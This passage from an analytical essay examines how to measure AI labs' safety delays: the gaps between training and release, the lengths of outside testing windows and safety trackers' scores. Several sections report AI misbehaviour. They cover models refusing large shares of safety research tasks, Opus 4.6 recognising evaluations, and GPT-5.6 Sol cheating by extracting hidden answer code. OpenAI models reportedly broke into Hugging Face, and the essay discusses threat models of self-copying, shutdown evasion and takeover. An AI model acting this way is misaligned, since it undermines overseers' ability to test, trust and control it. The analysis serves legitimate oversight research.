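The share of the lead spent on safety is then also a wide range. A 41-day safety delay is longer than a one-month lead but about a sixth of an eight-month lead. If the lead over the nearest rival may be zero, the share can't be meaningfully calculated, and an analyst should report the delay in days and say that the lead was too small to measure.

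## What does the time between training and release show?

Even when a lab's lead is too small to measure, an outsider can still count the days between the end of training and release. A lab that releases a model 30 days after training ends can have delayed the finished model for safety by at most 30 days. The actual safety delay may be much shorter, because the lab was probably also doing other work in that time, and the maximum depends on which dates the analyst chooses.

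### Choosing a start and an end

In the invented example, the lab had a model ready on 1 March and released it on 1 May, with a safety delay of 41 days. Suppose that pretraining had ended on 1 December and that staff had used an early version since 1 February. The delay is the same for every start date, but the gap around it changes:

| Start of the release gap | Gap | Part of the gap due to safety |
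|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining, 1 December | 151 days | 27% |
| First internal deployment, 1 February | 89 days | 46% |
| End of post-training, 1 March | 61 days | 67% |

The time from the end of pretraining to release includes all the ordinary work of turning a text predictor into a product. Counting from the end of post-training excludes that work, but also any extra weeks the lab spent training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The date of first internal deployment matters most for the race, because from then on the lab may be using the model to help build its successor.

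Researchers disagree about what internal deployment means. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. It rejects a definition limited to systems that only their developer can use. If a few employees try a checkpoint in February and researchers give it real work in April, internal deployment could have started in either month, depending on the definition.

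Labs seldom publish the dates needed to measure the time between training and release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found limited public evidence but concluded from it that companies sometimes use systems internally for long periods before releasing them. For example, OpenAI's voice generator, Voice Engine, was available inside the company for more than a year before release.

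The end of the gap is easier to date, but a model can have several release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, proposes recording when the developer announces the model, when it opens access on its own servers, when it publishes the weights, and when a given kind of user can run the model. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so many people who can download it still can't run it.

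### Where the dates come from

Companies' own statements are often vague. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released one model of that name in June 2024 and an upgraded one in October, and he did not make clear which he meant or whether he was counting post-training.

Leaks can be more precise, but they usually give only a latest possible date for the end of pretraining. On 24 March 2026, The Information reported on an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that pretraining of a model codenamed Spud was complete. He expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), so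 at least 30 days passed between the end of pretraining and release.

The true figure may be considerably higher. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reported that the Bank of New York had been testing the model in the weeks before release. If pretraining ended in late March, OpenAI had very little time to make the base model ready for a bank to test.

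The public record covers the stages of GPT-5.6's release better than its training. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, which Fortune (2026) covered that day. It opened the model to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

| Model | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
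| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "Training", 9 to 12 months before January 2025 | Release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | End of pretraining, 24 March 2026 at the latest | Release to paying users, 23 April 2026 | 30 days or more |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited release, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Kimi K3 | Hosted access, 16 July 2026 | Weights, 27 July 2026 | 11 days |

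Only the GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 rows measure the same thing. OpenAI's gap between training and release may have shrunk from seven months to one, but models were improving faster in 2026 than in 2022, so each month of that gap covered more progress.

### What OpenAI did with GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that the company then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which OpenAI published three weeks after the launch, says the company "waited over 6 months" to better understand the model's capabilities, benefits and risks.

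A common reply is that GPT-4 wasn't ready in August, and that much of the time went on making it useful. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, similarly told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining on fine-tuning the model to be both safer and easier to use. One method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.

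In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman says the work of making GPT-4 safer looks very similar to the rest of the work of building useful models. He calls a base model "not very useful", or at least not easy to use, and says RLHF is perhaps not even mostly an alignment technique, since it also makes the system more usable.

OpenAI's documents support this. According to the system card, the company used RLHF to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and to make fewer factual errors. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI attributes improvements in factuality, steerability and refusals to six months of "iteratively aligning" the model. The final version also handled longer texts and solved problems better than the versions outside testers had seen.

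The documents also show how much of the work ran in parallel:

- OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August, the month training ended. It used what they found to retrain the model, and then tested again.
- Microsoft researchers had an unrestricted version for six months while they worked on integrating it with the Bing search engine, according to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023).
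- Some of the feedback used in fine-tuning came from users of ChatGPT, Lowe told Kahn. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so OpenAI was still training GPT-4 at least three months after it had "finished".
- OpenAI ran an internal adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

All this supports the reply, but there is also evidence against it. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, told 80,000 Hours that the version he had by around October was already a huge improvement on anything public. He came to prefer it to web search and to seeing a doctor. OpenAI had trained that version to be purely helpful, and when Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinations and named targets. A later "safety" version refused blunt requests, but complied if he started its answer with a few agreeable words. OpenAI staff told him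 that they would not release the model in that form and that it would be "a little while". So during the two-month testing programme, OpenAI had a very capable, usable model, but Labenz saw no controls that worked.

OpenAI might not have sold that model in October even if it had had no safety concerns. The model still needed work on accuracy, and any company that cared only about its reputation would still hesitate to release a chatbot that helps plan murders. Fine-tuning may have remained rough into the new year. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, reached its first users in February 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile replies. Counting Bing as the release would also shorten the gap between training and release by about five weeks.

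OpenAI gives one reason for the six months that did not depend on testing. It worried that launching GPT-4 would intensify the race and lead developers to lower their safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that delaying another six months would reduce this risk, but OpenAI does not say whether it waited longer as a result. Any time it waited because of this concern counts toward the safety delay, even if nobody was doing safety work.

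The safety delay for GPT-4 was probably shorter than the six months OpenAI cited, because the company would have spent some of that time on fine-tuning anyway. It was probably still substantial, given what Labenz saw. To narrow that range, an analyst would have to estimate when OpenAI would otherwise have launched.

### Why parallel work cannot be added up

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date, so only work on that path causes delay. Suppose a lab finishes pretraining on day 0. Post-training takes 50 days, and safety tests on the post-trained model take another 30. The lab also starts product work on day 0, which takes 60 days, and begins building classifiers to detect misuse the same day, which takes 70. It can release the model on day 80, when the safety tests end.

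| Safety work the lab does | Release day | Days saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and classifiers | 80 | 0 |
| Tests only | 80 | 0 |
| Classifiers only | 70 | 10 |
| Neither | 60 | 20 |

This lab could truthfully claim 100 days of safety work, though the gap was 80 days and the safety delay was 20. The delay also can't be divided between the two tasks, because dropping the classifiers alone saves nothing, dropping the tests alone saves 10 days, and dropping both saves 20. If the product work took 90 days instead of 60, the lab would release on day 90 with or without the safety work, so the safety delay would be zero.

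The lab could still be very careful in that last case. It would have run the same tests and built the same classifiers, using as much staff time and as many chips, without using up any of its lead. In practice, parallel tasks compete for the same engineers and computers, so tasks off the critical path can slow those on it.

Outside testing of GPT-4 lasted for months but mostly ran alongside fine-tuning, so its length is weak evidence of how much it delayed the release. The cycle of retraining and retesting seems to have finished last. The delay due to safety therefore depends on how many rounds of that cycle OpenAI would have skipped if it had wanted only a useful product.

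### What can hold up a release

An outsider can look for evidence of each possible cause, though most of it is circumstantial.

| Cause | Public evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Better general skills in the launch version than in earlier ones | The same training also teaches refusals |
| Safety tests | Dates in system cards and evaluators' reports | Tests may run alongside other work |
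| Building safeguards | Later release wherever the safeguards are not ready | The lab may also lack servers there |
| Shortage of computing capacity | Usage limits, waiting lists, closure of other products | A general shortage need not delay a particular model |
| Product work | New apps launched with the model, partners' accounts of early access | The lab could have launched the apps later |
| Commercial timing | Launches close to a rival's, leaked plans | Labs release so often that coincidences are common |
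| Government review | Statements by officials and the company | They may disagree about whether the lab had a choice |

The evidence on safeguards is unusually clear for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 23 April, but withheld it from the API, the interface developers use to build their own products, until it had added more cybersecurity guardrails. The model was already good enough to sell, so the extra wait for API customers was probably mostly for safety.

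Evidence of a computing shortage usually concerns the company as a whole. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer named capacity, not demand, as the biggest bottleneck. OpenAI also decided to shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other priorities. A shortage this severe could well force a company to postpone a launch, but it probably didn't delay GPT-5.5 much, since the model came out about when Altman had predicted.

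Commercial pressure can also shorten the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes a "Code Red" at OpenAI since at least December 2025, as Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly. A lab under such pressure has good reason to rush all its work, including safety tests.

In 2026, government review became one cause of the gap between training and release. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did more testing before the public launch 13 days later.

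Those 13 days count as a safety delay, since security concerns caused them. But an analyst shouldn't treat them as evidence of OpenAI's caution, because the company said a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release a model. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what a lab would have done otherwise.

A White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval and told Axios that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). If so, the delay was OpenAI's choice. But the government had just forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI had reason to expect consequences if it refused. The suspension does not lengthen the release gap of either Anthropic model, since both were already public.

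Even in this case, other causes may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI planned to continue testing during the preview, and Altman said it made "many changes" after discussions with the administration. The public launch also included a new agent, ChatGPT Work. If the agent wasn't ready on 26 June, OpenAI might have waited a few days for it anyway. The company also says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its safeguards before the preview, but it gives no dates, so an outsider can't tell whether this work delayed the release.

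Government review before release may become routine. An executive order that President Trump signed in June directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before a broader release. This review could add a month to the time between training and release if officials start only after the lab has finished its own tests, but it may add nothing if they test the model at the same time as the lab.

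### Frequent releases and models that are never finished

A lab's release gap can't be inferred from how often it releases models. By Goldman's count, GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4, but that interval doesn't show how long OpenAI held either model. A lab with several models in progress can release one every six weeks and still hold each for six months, while a lab that trains one model a year might release it the day it is ready.

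The interval can also include training time. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. A lab could therefore release models less often without becoming more cautious.

Several releases can also share a base model. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web, so the releases in between had no new full pretraining run to count from. Suppose a lab finishes pretraining a base model on 1 January and releases versions of it on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. The gaps between the end of pretraining and release are 90, 181 and 273 days. The lab seems more patient with each release, even if it released every version as soon as it was ready.

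If a lab alternates between training and testing until launch, counting instead from the day it settled on the released checkpoint misses any safety delay during the earlier rounds of retraining. OpenAI had a launch version of GPT-4 by 10 March 2023. If it settled on that version the same day, the gap before release was four days, which is at least as misleading as the seven-month figure.

In such cases, early access by customers is a more useful sign, because it shows that the lab had a version good enough to give to someone outside, even if training continued afterwards. By this measure, GPT-4 was usable by about October 2022, when Labenz was testing it after his company got access through a customer preview. GPT-5.5 was usable when the Bank of New York was trying it out, some weeks before 23 April 2026. Customers may accept faults that a lab would not want the public to see, so these dates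 are better treated as the earliest plausible start of a safety delay than as the day the lab could have released the model.

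## What does the length of safety testing show?

Outside evaluators get a model before the public does, and they or the lab sometimes publish how long they had it. Access of only a few days doesn't necessarily mean the lab was careless, even if it looks short next to the months that passed before GPT-4's release. That depends on what the figure counts and how much testing happened outside that period.

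### Three ways to count the days

The length of safety testing can mean the time from the evaluator's first access to the launch, the number of days the evaluator had access, or the number of days on which it did any work. These lengths can differ widely, as they do in METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on 19 November 2025.

METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

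| What is counted | Dates in November | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First access to launch | 4 to 19 | 15 days |
| First access to preliminary report | 4 to 14 | 10 days |
| Bug warning to launch | 12 to 19 | 7 days |
| Bug warning to preliminary report | 12 to 14 | 2 days |

METR fairly describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. But apart from a few results on the early checkpoint, everything in the published report dates from after the bug warning, so the main tests took a week at most and perhaps not much more than two days. The first week was still useful, because METR learned how the model behaved and OpenAI answered METR's most important questions about how the model was trained.

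Testing can also take up only part of the access period. Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation one week of access to Claude Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to get dangerous help out of the model). Red-teaming may therefore have taken up less than half of the week.

### The published windows

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects publicly available figures on the length of safety testing. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. Chen spot-checked and corrected the entries, and he advises anyone who needs verified figures to check the original sources.

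Some of the original sources confirm Chen's entries. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, METR's log and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 give the same lengths as Chen, and OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gives one of the two lengths for o3. Chen's compilation is the only source for the rows below that name only Chen. The last row covers a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated with OpenAI's cooperation. A dash means that the row's sources give no figure.

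| Model and release date | Evaluator | First access to launch | Reported length of access or testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 7 days | OpenAI, METR |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI, Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | Chen |
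| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Less than a week | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 11 days or more | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | – | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days or more | 8 days | Chen |
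| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | METR | – | – | METR |

OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, while METR put it at "only three weeks". The two figures may well agree, since 15 working days are three weeks, but OpenAI does not specify whether it counted working days or calendar days.

As with GPT-4, the length of outside testing is weak evidence of how much it delayed GPT-5.5. SecureBio, which tests whether models can help with biological weapons, evaluated two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. Unless OpenAI needed those two weeks to act on the results, SecureBio's eight days of testing probably did not delay the release. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the limited release began, so measuring the testing period to the general release instead would add 13 days after the report was finished.

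Testing windows in the table sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. METR's access to OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Comparing the same evaluator and lab over time seems safer than fitting a single trend to all the rows. Even those comparisons rest on a few data points, all from models for which someone published a figure.

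### The 20-day norm

People often compare these windows with the 20 business days in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). At least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to an appendix to the code that Chen quotes. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, describes the same period as often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

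The norm of 20 business days is four weeks. In the table, only GPT-5 meets it, and only on the most generous count, which starts when METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch. METR shared preliminary results on the 17th of those weekdays. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the norm.

The other rows are not necessarily all breaches. Three of the models came out before the code existed. The sentence Chen quotes sets a time for evaluations but doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a lab could perhaps comply by having its own staff run the tests. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max might be one. METR judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which METR had examined three months earlier, and a follow-up evaluation can reasonably be shorter than the first.

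The four-week norm would use up much of a lab's lead in a close race if the testing did not overlap with other work. Four weeks is 23% of the 122-day lead in the invented example, but nearly all of a one-month lead. A short testing period may therefore reflect a short lead as much as a lack of concern about safety.

### The complaints about testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its most powerful models from months to days. According to the newspaper, some testers had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. METR had longer with o3, which doesn't contradict the report, since a lab can give one evaluator more time than another, but does mean that not every tester was limited to days.

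Fifteen months later, testers had similar complaints. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also said they had to share one connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage cap before they could run large tests. Bigger tests were also using more and more computing power. The head of one evaluation company, EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

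Testers have an interest in getting more access, and Axios does not tie their complaint about having only days to test to particular labs or models. Still, the complaint is consistent with the published figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 from earlier that year.

### When a short window is enough

OpenAI's documents give some support to its reply about efficiency. The company ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then ran a final round on the launched model. METR's seven days were a small part of the testing. A lab that tests this way can learn a lot before outside testers start, and it has less left to do at the end.

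Automated tests have their own weakness because AI models now do much of the grading. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects that most of the results in Anthropic's card for that model come from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic did check whether its models favor Claude, by having them grade transcripts that it attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Opus 4.5, the grader in Anthropic's automated audit, favored the transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but an unbiased grader can still overlook things.

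Labs also save time by reusing earlier work. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI skipped new human red-teaming and reused prompts from attacks on recent models, because those prompts still often succeeded. Testers had developed one set of prompts against o3-mini alone, so OpenAI expected that model to do badly on it. o3-mini gave safe answers only 26% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-4.5 and 63% for o1. This suggests that attacks work best on the model they were made for. If so, GPT-4.5 probably had weak points of its own that the old prompts missed, and finding those takes people and time.

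Slow tests can start on an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with access to an earlier snapshot of the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that anything above 2 would be an important signal, a threshold it considers very conservative. It concluded from automated tests that the released model performed as well as the snapshot. That is probably true, but with a result this close to the threshold, even a small improvement between snapshot and release could have mattered.

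Preparation also helps outside testers. The UK institute tested Opus 4.6 in three days, using tests it had already built. In these tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the model acts as a research assistant inside an AI lab and gets opportunities to sabotage safety research, while a second model simulates the user and the computer system. To make this realistic, the researchers copied the tools and request format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They had used the method on four earlier models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

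With all that in place, three working days were enough to compare Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. According to the institute's summary in Anthropic's card, Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the research, and it refused 26% of safety research tasks, while Opus 4.5 refused 60%. The institute also warned that a model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. Running the same tests for more days would do little to rule that out.

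### When it is not: Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, examined Opus 4.6 at about the same time and reached no verdict. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, which makes its good behavior weak evidence of alignment.

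Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it decided that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time. A summary that Apollo co-wrote and Anthropic published cautions against treating the testing as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, ten days after Apollo got the second checkpoint. According to Chen, Apollo had less testing time than the dates suggest.

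This is the clearest case in Chen's compilation of time limiting what an outside evaluator could conclude. It doesn't show that Anthropic refused to wait, because the summary doesn't mention whether Apollo asked for more time. The tests were also part of the difficulty. In the UK institute's simulations, the same model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The two groups may have counted differently, but the institute's work to make its simulations realistic probably explains some of the gap.

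Even so, the institute's low figure is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising tests. When the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo had good reason to think it needed new experiments, but it had less than two weeks, which left little time to develop them.

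Mowshowitz thinks a few days are not enough for outside testers, but he also expects that proper testing would probably have supported releasing Opus 4.6. A lab can therefore reach the right decision on too little evidence. A short period of outside testing reveals little about how cautious a lab is if the lab documents long tests of its own and the outside evaluators could answer their questions. It is more worrying if the evaluators had to stop before they could answer them, as Apollo did.

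### Risks that arrive before the release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares testing before public release to crash-testing a car. Crash tests come before the sale because the main danger is to the customer. With AI, some of the dangers arise inside the lab, before the model has any customers. A model might speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage, or copy itself and evade shutdown.

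In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own while OpenAI was testing them for safety, Axios reported. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training.

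The invented example shows how much of a lab's internal use a testing window before release can miss. The lab's staff start using an early version of the model on 1 February, and the lab releases the model on 1 May. If an evaluator gets access on 20 April, it has 11 days to test, and the lab has already used the model for 78 days without outside testing. The lab could meet the 20-day norm by giving access on 3 April, but that would still leave 61 days of use without outside testing. If it kept the 20 April start and postponed the release to 18 May, the evaluator would have its four weeks and the lab would look more patient, but the period without outside testing would still be 78 days.

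METR has responded by also forecasting what a developer's models might soon be able to do. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it looked six months ahead, assuming OpenAI could have had similarly capable models in-house 60 days before release. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR's upper projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, which it considered too low to allow an AI takeover. Such a forecast covers some internal use that a test of one model would miss, but it fails if progress suddenly speeds up.

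METR has since proposed more direct methods in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It offers to analyze a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. This work doesn't have to be done in the days before a launch. METR's earlier risk assessment exercises ran from February to March and from August to October 2026.

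### What a reader needs besides the number of days

The level of access can matter more than the length of testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. Souly and colleagues had the full chain of thought for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5, so they had less evidence for their finding of no sabotage by GPT-5.

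Good access did not give METR a reliable measurement, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
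| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A longer testing window might have allowed METR to write tasks that are harder to cheat on, but more days with the same tasks would not have solved the problem. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported its model's misbehavior in the internal incidents, but added that whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring cannot be checked in a traditional test before release.

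An outsider who reads that an evaluator had "two weeks of access" also needs to know how many tokens it could use per minute, because a low cap can make a long window too short. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and checked 385 attempts for cheating. If every attempt used its full budget, the total would be about 12.3 billion tokens. That would take 8.6 days at a hypothetical cap of one million tokens a minute, or almost 26 days if three evaluators shared the cap equally. Most attempts probably need far fewer tokens, since METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, but an evaluator that cannot give the model enough tokens may underestimate it.

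The checkpoint the evaluator tested also matters. METR spent its seven days testing an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. The UK institute also tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, but later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. A short confirmation like this takes little work and makes the earlier testing much more useful.

Finally, a reader needs to know what would have happened if the results had been bad. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation, and METR warns that the public should not rely on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without a verdict from Apollo. The US government had far more influence over GPT-5.6, whose first release OpenAI limited at the government's request. A lab risks its lead when it gives an evaluator the power to delay a launch, even if the evaluator needs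 only three days and finds nothing wrong, but not when it gives an evaluator a month after fixing the launch date.

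## What data have trackers gathered?

Chen's compilation records little beyond how long evaluators had a model. Several organisations gather broader evidence on how careful AI companies are and publish it as grades, percentages or counts. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, rates safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives SaferAI's method and results. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies' openness in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI Lab Watch (2025) is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier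 AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same frameworks as SaferAI but doesn't score them.

| Tracker | Subject | Method | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | Seven outside experts grade six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Frameworks of 12 companies | Researchers score 65 weighted criteria from 0 to 100% | Paper of December 2025; online ratings updated in July 2026 |
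| Stanford CRFM | Openness of 13 companies | 100 indicators | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices of seven companies | Seven weighted categories | September 2025 |
| METR | Frameworks of 12 companies | Count of shared elements, with quotations | December 2025 |

AI Lab Watch seems to have ended, since Stein-Perlman now lists it as previous work. The others are current enough to use, but data in this field can go out of date within a few months. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, long before Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

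### How the companies score

Anthropic comes first on all three scorecards that cover the leading labs' safety practices or frameworks, with marks that would worry most students.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% | 21% |
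| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | – | 1% |

The scorecards disagree mostly because they measure different things. For example, Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to model risks and to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to its own discretion, which lowers its score. Stein-Perlman also gave credit for research and testing, where Meta had demonstrated much less.

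G42 placed third in SaferAI's ratings, at 24%, although it is nowhere near the top of the capability rankings and so had no lead to spend on safety. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. That may have given G42 an advantage, or companies that take advice from a rater may simply write better documents.

The Transparency Index separates the leading labs least. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which reports the latest edition, places Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the exact middle and suggests that they want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into participating.

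The average openness score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37. Some of this fall is probably artificial, because Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Still, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford HAI, which CRFM is part of, also found that frontier labs are disclosing less.

METR's count includes the clauses most relevant to spending a lead. In December 2025, nine of the 12 frameworks set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. The count was soon out of date. METR had used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic dropped its pause commitment two months later. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or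 voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. All four companies' frameworks were among the eight that METR had counted as setting conditions for halting development.

### Why a high score does not show that a lab waited

A company can earn most of these points without delaying a launch, by using staff time to publish risk thresholds, appoint a risk officer and protect whistleblowers. In the invented example, a lab with the best framework in the industry could release its model on 1 March with a safety delay of zero, while a lab with no framework could hold the same model until 1 May and spend a third of its lead.

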